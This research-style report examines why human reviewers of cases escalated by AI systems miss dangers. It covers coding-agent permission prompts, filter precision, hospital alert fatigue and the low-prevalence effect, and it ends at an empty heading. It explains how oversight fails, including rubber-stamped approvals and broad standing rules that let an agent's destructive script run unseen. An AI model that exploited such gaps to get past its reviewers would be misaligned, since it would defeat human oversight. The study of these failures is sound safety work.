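# Alarm fatigue and lost context in human review of escalated AI cases

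## How selective escalation works and how it can fail

In selective escalation, an automated system handles most cases alone and passes the rest to a human reviewer for a decision. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on Facebook, where an algorithm deals with posts that plainly break the rules and a team of moderators screens the remaining posts. AI coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a developer's computer, work similarly when they pause to ask permission.

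Selective escalation saves human attention, but a reviewer who sees only escalated cases may stop reading them, lose track of the wider situation, or lose the skill to judge them. Few studies have looked at this kind of review directly. Much of the relevant evidence comes from hospital alerts, laboratory alarms and older forms of automation, and it applies only as far as those settings resemble a queue of escalated cases.

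### The path of a case

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder. The proposal first goes through a filter, a rule or model that decides which cases go to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes a simple version in which the filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold, the action runs without anyone being notified. Otherwise it waits for a reviewer. The agent deletes the folder if the reviewer approves, and otherwise has to stop or find another way.

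Escalation means handing a case to a person, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases handed over. Lowering the threshold raises the rate. A false alarm is an escalated case that needed no intervention. A miss is a harmful case that gets through, either because the filter never escalated it (a filter miss) or because the reviewer approved it (a reviewer miss). Both kinds of miss tend to go unnoticed. An organisation finds filter misses mainly by reviewing an audit sample, which is drawn at random from the cases the filter did not escalate. It can look for reviewer misses by adding seeded cases, whose right answers it already knows, to the queue without telling reviewers which they are.

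All of this assumes that someone can tell which cases needed intervention. Turan used a language model in place of human reviewers, having it label 125 coding-agent actions in three personas. The personas agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The "pragmatic" persona marked 87 of the actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Model personas are a weak substitute for people, but their disagreement suggests that what counts as a false alarm often depends on the organisation's standard of risk.

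### Three kinds of queue

Escalated cases reach people for quite different reasons, and a reviewer can infer different things from the mere fact of being asked.

Some queues consist of permission requests triggered by fixed rules. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the software checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. In the documentation's example, the agent requests permission to run a project's test suite. The reviewer sees the command, a short description, a notice that the command requires approval, and a choice of answers. The prompt doesn't indicate how dangerous the command is, because the process doesn't estimate this. In manual mode, commands longer than 10,000 characters always trigger a prompt because the software cannot fully analyse them. One of the answers, "Yes, and don't ask again", can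 save a permanent rule that allows matching commands. The reviewer can therefore change the filter, and may do so out of impatience as easily as out of judgement.

Other queues hold the cases the AI is unsure about. In deferral, also called selective prediction, the system withholds its own decision so that a person can make it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built such a system for wildlife photographs, many of which contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of models scores each image between 0 and 1. The system labels images with scores near either end and defers those that fall between two thresholds. The researchers tried pairs of thresholds and kept the most accurate pair whose deferral rate stayed under a cap. They settled on deferring 1% of images. On their data, individual people were right 96.1%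 of the time and the models 97.2%, while a perfect division of the images between them would have reached 99.4%. People and models evidently erred on different images, which is why deferral can help. But deferral misses confident mistakes, because an image that the models wrongly score near 1 never reaches a person.

The remaining kind of queue contains alerts about suspected harm, such as the warning that interrupts a doctor prescribing a drug the patient may be allergic to. Monitoring after the event also produces such queues. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) draws on user sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged for review, although a model rather than a person graded the harm. Because each alert amounts to a claim that something is wrong, people can track how often the alerts are right, and every false alarm gives them a reason to discount the next alert.

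Real systems mix these types. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which fixed rules first clear actions such as reading files, and a classifier judges the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally tries another route. The system escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The kind of queue also determines what form fatigue takes. Alarm fatigue means that people respond less to alerts after receiving many, most of them uninformative. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes clinicians who become desensitised to safety alerts and so fail to respond to important ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, called the concept poorly defined and distinguished two mechanisms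 that it tends to blur together: overload from the amount of work, and desensitisation from receiving the same alert repeatedly.

When a tired clinician dismisses a warning or a tired approver clicks "approve", the action goes ahead, even though the clinician is rejecting the machine's output and the approver is accepting it. Dismissing an alert, known as an override, may also be the right decision. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that overrides became more likely with each additional alert, but its explanation was that many alerts concerned refills of a drug the patient might already have taken without trouble, rather than fatigue. A count of overrides or approvals therefore cannot separate inattention from good judgment. Comparison between the two settings is also limited because the clinician chose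 the drug and knows the patient, whereas the approver is judging a step that an agent devised.

### A running example

In an invented example, an agent performs 1,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The same arithmetic applies to any real queue. Prevalence, the share of harmful cases in a given set, is 2% across the day's actions. The operator can choose between a strict filter and a broad one.

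| | Strict filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Actions escalated | 60 | 400 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 15 | 19 |
| False alarms | 45 | 381 |
| Precision | 25% | 4.75% |
| Filter misses | 5 | 1 |
| Share of harmless actions escalated | 4.6% | 38.9% |

Precision is the share of escalated cases that needed intervention, so it is also the prevalence of such cases in the reviewer's queue. The broad filter catches four more dangerous actions, but the reviewer has to read 340 more cases, or 85 for each additional dangerous action.

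Even the strict filter yields three false alarms for every real one, though it leaves more than 95% of harmless actions alone. The reason is that harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, and a small slice of a very large group is still a lot of cases. Write $p$ for the prevalence in all the work, $s$ for the share of dangerous actions that the filter escalates and $f$ for the share of harmless ones. Then

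$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}.$$

As $p$ shrinks, the term with $f$ takes over.

A filter's precision, the share of the actions it stops that are dangerous, depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are, as Anthropic's published error rates show. Its classifier stopped 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 real cases. If a filter with those rates sent everything it stopped to a person, its precision would be about 81% when 2% of actions are dangerous, about 17% when one in 1,000 is, and about 2% when one in 10,000 is. A quick first stage in the same system, tuned to catch more, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Used alone, it would have a precision of about 18% when 2% of actions are dangerous and about 1% when one in 1,000 is.

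Low prevalence seems to be normal for agents at work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 720 crossed the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may act freely, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. An automated reviewer refused seven of them. If those seven were roughly the actions that needed stopping, a human reviewer's queue would have had a precision of about 1%, well below that of the broad filter in the example. This is a rough estimate, because the ratios vary with the set-up and the automated reviewer also makes mistakes.

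### Three suspected failures

Rubber-stamping is approving a case without examining it enough to notice a reason to refuse. It is a risk in the broad queue, where a reviewer who approves all 400 cases unread is right about 381 of them. That 95% accuracy would look respectable in a report, but the reviewer has missed all 19 cases that should have been refused. The suspected causes of rubber-stamping are volume and predictability, and the obvious remedy is to send fewer cases or more informative ones.

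Loss of situation awareness, by contrast, comes from seeing too little of the agent's work. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. With the strict filter, the reviewer sees only 60 of 1,000 actions, scattered through the day. A request to delete a folder may look harmless on its own, but it would alarm anyone who had watched the agent put the only copy of a database there an hour earlier. Human-factors researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty people have intervening effectively after automation has been doing the work. A shorter queue does not solve this problem. The reviewer needs to be given the missing context or be involved enough in the work to have it already.

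Deskilling is the loss of an ability from doing a task less often or only with assistance, and it would develop over months or years. A developer who no longer writes database code may read every line of a proposed change, along with its full history, and still not see what is wrong with it. The remedy would be practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills its operators need in an emergency. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, so it makes deskilling among reviewers plausible but does not show that it happens.

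A thought experiment in which the reviewer rereads a missed case slowly and carefully helps tell these failures apart. If they now catch the problem, the cause was rubber-stamping. If they catch it only after seeing what the agent had been doing, they lacked awareness of the situation. If they have time and context and still miss it, they probably lack the skill. Automation bias, which means accepting a system's output or the absence of an alert instead of checking for oneself, can contribute to any of these failures. A reviewer may trust the agent's account of its plan, or take the fact that the strict filter did not escalate 940 actions as proof that nothing is wrong.

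The distinction between alarm fatigue and lost context matters because fixing one can worsen the other. Cutting the queue from 400 cases to 60 should ease fatigue, but it also gives the reviewer less practice and a narrower view of the work.

### The assumption of a fixed human

Research on learning to defer, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to choose between deciding and handing over, mostly leaves these failures out. In Mozannar and Sontag's standard formulation, a classifier $h$ predicts the answer for a case $x$, and a rejector $r$ chooses who decides: 0 for the classifier, 1 for the human expert. The true answer is $y$ and the expert's answer is $m$. Training aims to minimise

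$$L(h,r) = \Pr\big(r(x)=0 \text{ and } h(x)\neq y\big) + \Pr\big(r(x)=1 \text{ and } m\neq y\big),$$

where $\Pr$ is the probability of an event for a case drawn at random. The first term covers the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps, the second the expert's mistakes on the cases handed over. In words, the loss is the rate at which whoever made the decision got it wrong. (A more general version allows some errors to cost more than others and adds a charge for consulting the expert.) The best policy follows directly: defer whenever the expert's chance of being right on that case is at least as high as the classifier's. If the classifier is 90% likely to be right and the expert 95%, the case goes to the expert.

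Here the expert's chance of being right depends only on the case, not on how many cases came before, how many were false alarms, or how long ago the expert last did the job unaided. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most existing methods treat experts as "static oracles". The assumption is practical because developers can train a system on past human answers without running a new study. But Bondi and colleagues point out that the people who supplied such answers often did not know they were part of a human-AI team. Their accuracy was measured on a different job from reviewing cases that an AI escalates.

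There is direct evidence that human accuracy drifts. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In a set of everyday images labelled online, the paper also reports nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. Neither finding concerns escalated cases, and because the nine annotators were selected for their decline, they don't show how common it is. Both findings describe drift over time, but with escalation, the filter's own choices may also change the reviewer. A few recent models, including Zhang's and Turan's, include this effect.

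In the running example, if reviewers catch the same fraction of dangerous actions in either queue, the broad filter always leads to more catches, because its queue contains 19 dangerous actions rather than 15. But accuracy may differ between the queues. If a reviewer with 60 cases catches all 15 dangerous ones, a reviewer with 400 must catch at least 16 of 19, or 84%, for the broad filter to be safer. If that reviewer catches fewer than 15, the broad filter makes the system less safe, even though the filter itself misses fewer dangerous actions. The choice of filter therefore depends on how reviewers' accuracy changes with the queue they are given, and determining that requires evidence about people.

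## How people respond when most alerts are false

Hospitals have used something like the broad filter for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, bedside monitors sound when a reading leaves its set range, and most of these warnings need no action. Clinicians dismiss or ignore a great many of them. There are at least three explanations, and each calls for a different fix.

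The overload explanation is that people have limited attention. If so, they should respond to fewer alerts when several arrive at once, when the case is complicated or when the day is busy, and to more again once the workload eases.

With repeated exposure, people become desensitised to an alert and stop noticing it, however accurate it is. They should therefore respond most often just after the alert launches and less often as it becomes familiar. Changing its appearance should restore some of their attention.

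Reasonable discounting does not involve fatigue. If nineteen alerts in twenty have been wrong, someone who gives the next one little weight is drawing a sound conclusion from experience. Their response should follow precision, the share of alerts that are correct, so it should hold steady for years if precision does. It should also rise after an alert that turns out to matter. A better filter would reduce this kind of discounting, but rest and a new colour scheme would have no effect on it.

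The explanations can all be true at once, and researchers don't always separate them. Ancker and colleagues count uninformative alerts as a source of overload because somebody has to read and dismiss each one. The difference matters in practice because a rested reviewer with a light workload should do well if the problem is overload, but no better than anyone else if the problem is that the alerts are usually wrong.

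### Reminders and drug alerts in primary care

Ancker and colleagues tested the overload and desensitisation explanations using the records of 112 clinicians at a network of community health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The data included about 1.27 million clinical reminders and about 326,000 warnings of drug interactions and allergies. The reminders, which usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record, recommended care such as a vaccine or a cancer screening. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

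Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit, and just under 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower, again in relative terms, for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The pattern for drug warnings was similar but weaker, partly because acceptance of them was already close to zero.

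The number of patients clinicians saw or appointments they held in a year made no detectable difference to how many reminders they accepted. This is evidence against the simplest overload explanation, that clinicians accept fewer reminders when they have more work. However, yearly totals do not show short busy periods, and the records did not cover interruptions or time pressure.

The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, and clinicians differ in many ways. Oddly, in the same analysis, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted *more* reminders, by a factor of 1.9 for each additional warning. The researchers suspected that an unmeasured trait of the patients, such as taking many medicines, explained this. If a hidden difference between patients can nearly double acceptance, another could account for part of the 30% drop.

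Ancker and colleagues cite two smaller studies that also point to overload. In a chart review by Miller and colleagues (2011), experts identified which overrides of interaction alerts were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a randomised trial of public health messages, Baseman and colleagues (2013) found that the odds of remembering a message fell by 41% with each additional message per week. However, a review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

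The test of desensitisation was much weaker because only six new reminders had a long enough history, with responses from 46 clinicians. Acceptance of one, a 2012 reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65, peaked early and then fell, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. So there was no sign that clinicians became desensitised to a particular reminder. But the health centres had used the same record system since 2003, and a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Clinicians may have stopped noticing reminders in general long before the new ones appeared, and this test couldn't detect that.

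When clinicians had overridden the first reminder in a series, they overrode 87.9% of the repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who has already decided that a warning doesn't apply to a patient has good reason to override it again. Habit would produce the same figures, so they don't prove discounting, but they fit it at least as well as they fit overload.

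There is one well-known case of response declining over time. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians whose electronic health record (EHR) software alerted them to patients who might suit a clinical trial. The physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and to about 35% after 36 weeks. The decline averaged 2.7% per period, each period being two weeks. (Ancker and colleagues give it as 2.7% a week, but that would have taken the rate below 20%.)

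Desensitisation may not explain why physicians responded to fewer alerts. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that the rate at which they referred patients to the trial fell from about 33% to 9%. If the response and referral rates are both shares of all alerts, physicians referred a patient after two-thirds of their responses at the start and only a quarter at the end. Perhaps they had already approached the most suitable patients, in which case the alerts had become less useful and responding to fewer of them was sensible.

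The physicians had also seen few of these alerts, so they had little chance to become numb to them. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a total of 907, or about five per physician over eight months. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive the alerts, but the decline is a trend within that one group, so the randomisation doesn't help to explain it.

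### What an override rate leaves out

Prescribers override a large share of the alerts they receive. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses also checked the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

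A high override rate can mean that clinicians are usually right to dismiss alerts or usually wrong to, and monitoring the rate alone won't show which. Poly and colleagues tabulate results from a study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, in which clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function. The checkers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Across all of the study's roughly 157,000 alerts, clinicians overrode 52%, and 53% of those overrides were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*.

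"Appropriate" is hard to define consistently. In one intensive-care study in the review, by Rehr and colleagues, none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts counted as appropriate. In another, by Wong and colleagues, 82% of overrides did. Checkers within the same study generally agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.97), so the gap probably comes from different alerts or criteria rather than careless checking. Judging by Turan's three personas, the same difficulty arises with AI agents. The distinction still matters to patients, because all five reviewed studies that examined harm from drugs found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

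More recent data show that a very high override rate can be mostly justified and still be worrying. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In about 90% of cases, the drug was only related to the one on the patient's allergy list. In 70%, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The paper suggests that the hospital might safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts.

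Prescribers were rubber-stamping these alerts, even if nearly every decision was correct. If they had weighed each alert, they would have been more careful with some than with others, and they hardly were. They overrode 98.8% of alerts when the hospital had no record of the patient taking the drug, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often see these alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

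Doctors in a Korean emergency department responded somewhat differently to alerts that deserved different responses. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied software that displays warnings within the order form without interrupting the doctor. Doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts. The rate was 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill, and it was 51.9% for allergy alerts. Senior doctors overrode fewer alerts than residents did (55.9% against 64.2%), although experienced doctors might feel less need of the advice. The contrast with Alabama can't be confidently attributed to the gentler design, because the two hospitals differ in many other ways and two-thirds of the Korean alerts concerned doses rather than allergies.

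A change in an override rate is no easier to interpret than the rate itself. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, cite two studies in which overrides of allergy alerts became more common. The rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013 in one study, and from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006 in the other. Either increase could mean that clinicians had become more numb to the alerts or that more of the alerts were pointless. Légat and colleagues note that outdated and inaccurate allergy records are a persistent problem.

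A falling override rate can also mislead, because it can fall without reviewers paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose the pharmacists receive 100 alerts, override 93 and accept 7. If the hospital removes 50 alerts that they would have overridden, they now override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without responding differently to any of them. Removing the alerts may still have been worthwhile for the time it saved.

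Another hospital's experience suggests that attention doesn't automatically return when unimportant alerts are removed. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 81% of physicians felt overwhelmed by the volume of alerts and 55% admitted to dismissing them unread. The hospital then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The reassuring interpretation is that the removed alerts had not been affecting prescribing. But there was also no sign that doctors made better use of the remaining alerts, although prescribing patterns are an insensitive measure of that.

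### Nurses and bedside alarms

Monitor alarms provide a different kind of evidence from software alerts because researchers can time the response. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue for keeping the two apart because they come from different sources and call for different actions. Monitor alarms are a looser comparison for a review queue, but the same question applies to both: how does a run of useless alarms affect the next response?

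For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it correctly reported the patient's state and led, or should have led, to an intervention or consultation. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about patients' conditions were accurate but only 12.9% were actionable. On the general ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%. A filter can therefore be accurate and still produce mostly alarms that need no action.

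The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Setting and earlier non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
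|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, the slowdown was clear at every level. On the ward, the median response time barely changed and was lowest in the noisiest group, but the slower responses became slower still. After 80 or more useless alarms, a quarter of the potentially critical ones went unanswered for almost an hour. The difference between the two noisier groups was not statistically significant in either setting.

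The study was too small to adjust for other factors, and workload is the obvious alternative explanation. When a patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours, that patient or one nearby may also be keeping the nurse busy. Bonafide and colleagues describe their result as consistent with alarm fatigue, not as proof of it. If the effect is real, the design shows that it can build up within a single shift.

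In a larger study, Bonafide's team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Yet the nurses responded to the 50 actionable alarms in about a minute on average, as HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reported. The nurses evidently had some way to tell which alarms mattered, so they had not simply gone numb.

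Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* lists factors associated with faster responses, and each of the three explanations fits some of them. Nurses responded faster early in the shift and when they had only one patient, which fits overload. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster, as one would expect if years of exposure dull the response or teach people how little most alarms mean. Nurses also responded faster after an earlier alarm that had needed intervention. Bonafide and colleagues had predicted this in 2015, reasoning that a real emergency would make nurses take the patient's later alarms more seriously. This result fits discounting but is hard to explain by desensitisation, under which another alarm should only dull the response further.

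Nurses who lose confidence in alarms let them keep sounding and respond late. People who approve an AI agent's actions would instead respond too hastily if they lost confidence in the alerts, because the agent sits idle until someone answers and the easiest answer is yes.

### When discounting is reasonable

Unlike hospitals, laboratory experiments can control how reliable an alarm is, and they confirm that people learn its reliability. Bonafide and colleagues cite two such experiments from 1995 as evidence that people exposed to many false alarms soon ignore alarms or respond to them more slowly. In one of these, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people alarms of varying reliability and found that most participants engaged in probability matching, which means responding to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true, such as about a quarter of all alarms when a quarter are real.

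Matching is a strange policy. If nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones, someone who answers a quarter of them will catch only a quarter of the real dangers, and three-quarters of their effort will still go on false alarms. When all the alarms look alike, it makes sense to answer either all of them or none. Let $q$ be the precision of the alerts, $L$ the loss that a check prevents when the danger is real, and $c$ the cost of checking one case. If a check always catches the danger, it is worth making when

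$$qL > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{L}{c} > \frac{1}{q}.$$

In the running example, the strict filter has a precision of 25%, so a check is worth doing if missing a danger would be more than 4 times as bad as doing the check. With the broad filter the ratio is about 21, and with a precision of 1% it is 100. All of these thresholds are easily met when a check takes half a minute and the danger is the loss of a company's database. A reviewer who correctly believes that an alert is probably false can therefore still be wrong to ignore it.

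This argument assumes that the alerts look alike, and often they don't. The nurses who reached the critical alarms within a minute were answering some alarms and neglecting others, which is a good policy for people who can tell the difference. The hospital alerts described above are easier to tell apart because they come from fixed rules and thresholds. A doctor can learn that warnings about a related drug are usually false and that warnings about the exact drug are false less often. It isn't obvious that a reviewer could learn the patterns in a machine-learning classifier's false alarms in the same way. If there is no pattern that a person can see, reviewers will discount the true alerts as much as the false ones.

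Human-factors researchers, following Joachim Meyer, divide trust in a warning system into two behaviours. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is leaving things alone when there is no warning. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the expectation that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Students performed a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more than the miss-prone aid did.

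A reviewer who sees only escalated cases has little choice about reliance. With the strict filter, they can't inspect the 940 actions that were never escalated, however little they trust the filter. Students who lost faith in their aid could start watching the system themselves, but the reviewer can only change how they treat the cases they receive, so false alarms damage only compliance.

Air traffic control provides the best-known case in which false alarms seem to have done little harm. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings that two aircraft were on course to pass too close. Nearly half were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded later. Controllers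 had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

The air traffic result shows that false alarms needn't cause people to miss real ones, but the controllers worked under conditions that selective escalation usually removes. The result therefore doesn't show that reviewers can tolerate a filter that is wrong half the time. The controllers had been watching the traffic all along, so they could judge an alert against what they already knew. A reviewer who first sees a case when it is escalated doesn't have that knowledge. The precision was also far better than in the hospital studies, with about one alert in two being true, compared with one in a hundred on the children's ward.

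### When real cases are rare

There is evidence that even people who examine an alert are more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where a person looks through a picture for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase.

Wolfe and colleagues first measured the effect in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

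In these screening tasks, as in case review, people can look for as long as they choose. Older vigilance research used brief signals that vanished if people looked away. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. Time to look is evidently not enough to prevent misses. Nobody should expect the percentages to carry over to case review, though, because finding a shape in a picture is a different skill from seeing that a command will delete the wrong folder.

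Researchers are still studying why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If that holds for other kinds of review, telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to help much.

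Several more promising remedies have also failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect. Making people respond more slowly, which resembles a forced delay before approval, didn't help. Neither did having two people search together, which resembles adding a second approver. The only change that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

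A more direct option for the filter's designer is to raise the prevalence in the queue itself, as the strict filter does. At the most favourable laboratory miss rate, 7%, a reviewer of the strict queue would catch about 14 of the 15 dangerous actions. A reviewer of the broad queue who missed 30% would catch about 13 of the 19. So the effect of rarity alone could cancel the broad filter's advantage. This comparison favours the strict queue, because the 7% comes from a prevalence of 50% and the 30% from a prevalence of 1%, and both queues lie between those extremes. With a smaller difference in miss rates, the reviewer of the broad queue would still catch more.

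## Whether people read the approval requests of AI agents

When a coding agent asks permission under fixed rules, very few of the requests its user sees are dangerous. Research on hospital alerts and rare targets suggests that people will review such requests poorly. More direct evidence appeared in 2026. Anthropic published usage records and an experiment in which more than a thousand people received a planted dangerous command, and outside researchers ran several smaller studies.

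### What users see, and how often

In its original default mode, Claude Code shows the kind of prompt described earlier before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's example offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands that begin the same way; yes, and switch to automated review; and no. The first three let the command run.

Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to these prompts, often in the middle of other work. It gives no count per session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions in which agents made more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. A tool call is a step such as reading a file or running a command, and many need no permission, so there are fewer prompts than tool calls. If half of the calls needed permission, a developer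 would still be interrupted about 30 times per session. A developer whom Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported 97%, which means refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. The company doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and requests. People may have become less careful, or the requests may have changed.

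Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex, while accepting that most of the requests are probably safe. But if most are safe, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Let $p$ be the prevalence of dangerous requests, $a$ the share of harmless requests that a user approves, and $m$ the share of dangerous ones that the user approves. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = (1-p)\,a + p\,m.$$

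Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous, roughly the share suggested by the Codex snapshot described earlier, and that users refuse 2.5% of harmless requests because they'd prefer a different approach. A user who catches every dangerous request will approve 96.5% of all requests, and one who catches none will approve 97.5%. The reported 97% is halfway between these two rates.

Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they aren't approving everything by habit. However, people have many reasons to reject a safe plan, so the contrast doesn't show that users should refuse more commands.

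### Standing permissions

Approval rates also leave out the requests that users have switched off. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic said 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python. Its wording leaves unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because a Python script can also delete files or send data.

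About 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Suppose a user approves one harmless Python script and adds a rule that allows all Python scripts. If the agent later writes a destructive script, nobody will see an approval request. The approval rate won't include this filter miss.

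The rules are broad partly because of how the prompts are designed. UpGuard, a security company, analysed 18,470 Claude configuration files from public code repositories. It explains that a rule has to cover similar versions of a command to be useful, and that Claude can end up proposing permission to fetch any web address or run any Python script. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. In their survey, though, 22.4% of the developers who answered the permission questions refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time.

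### The planted-command experiment

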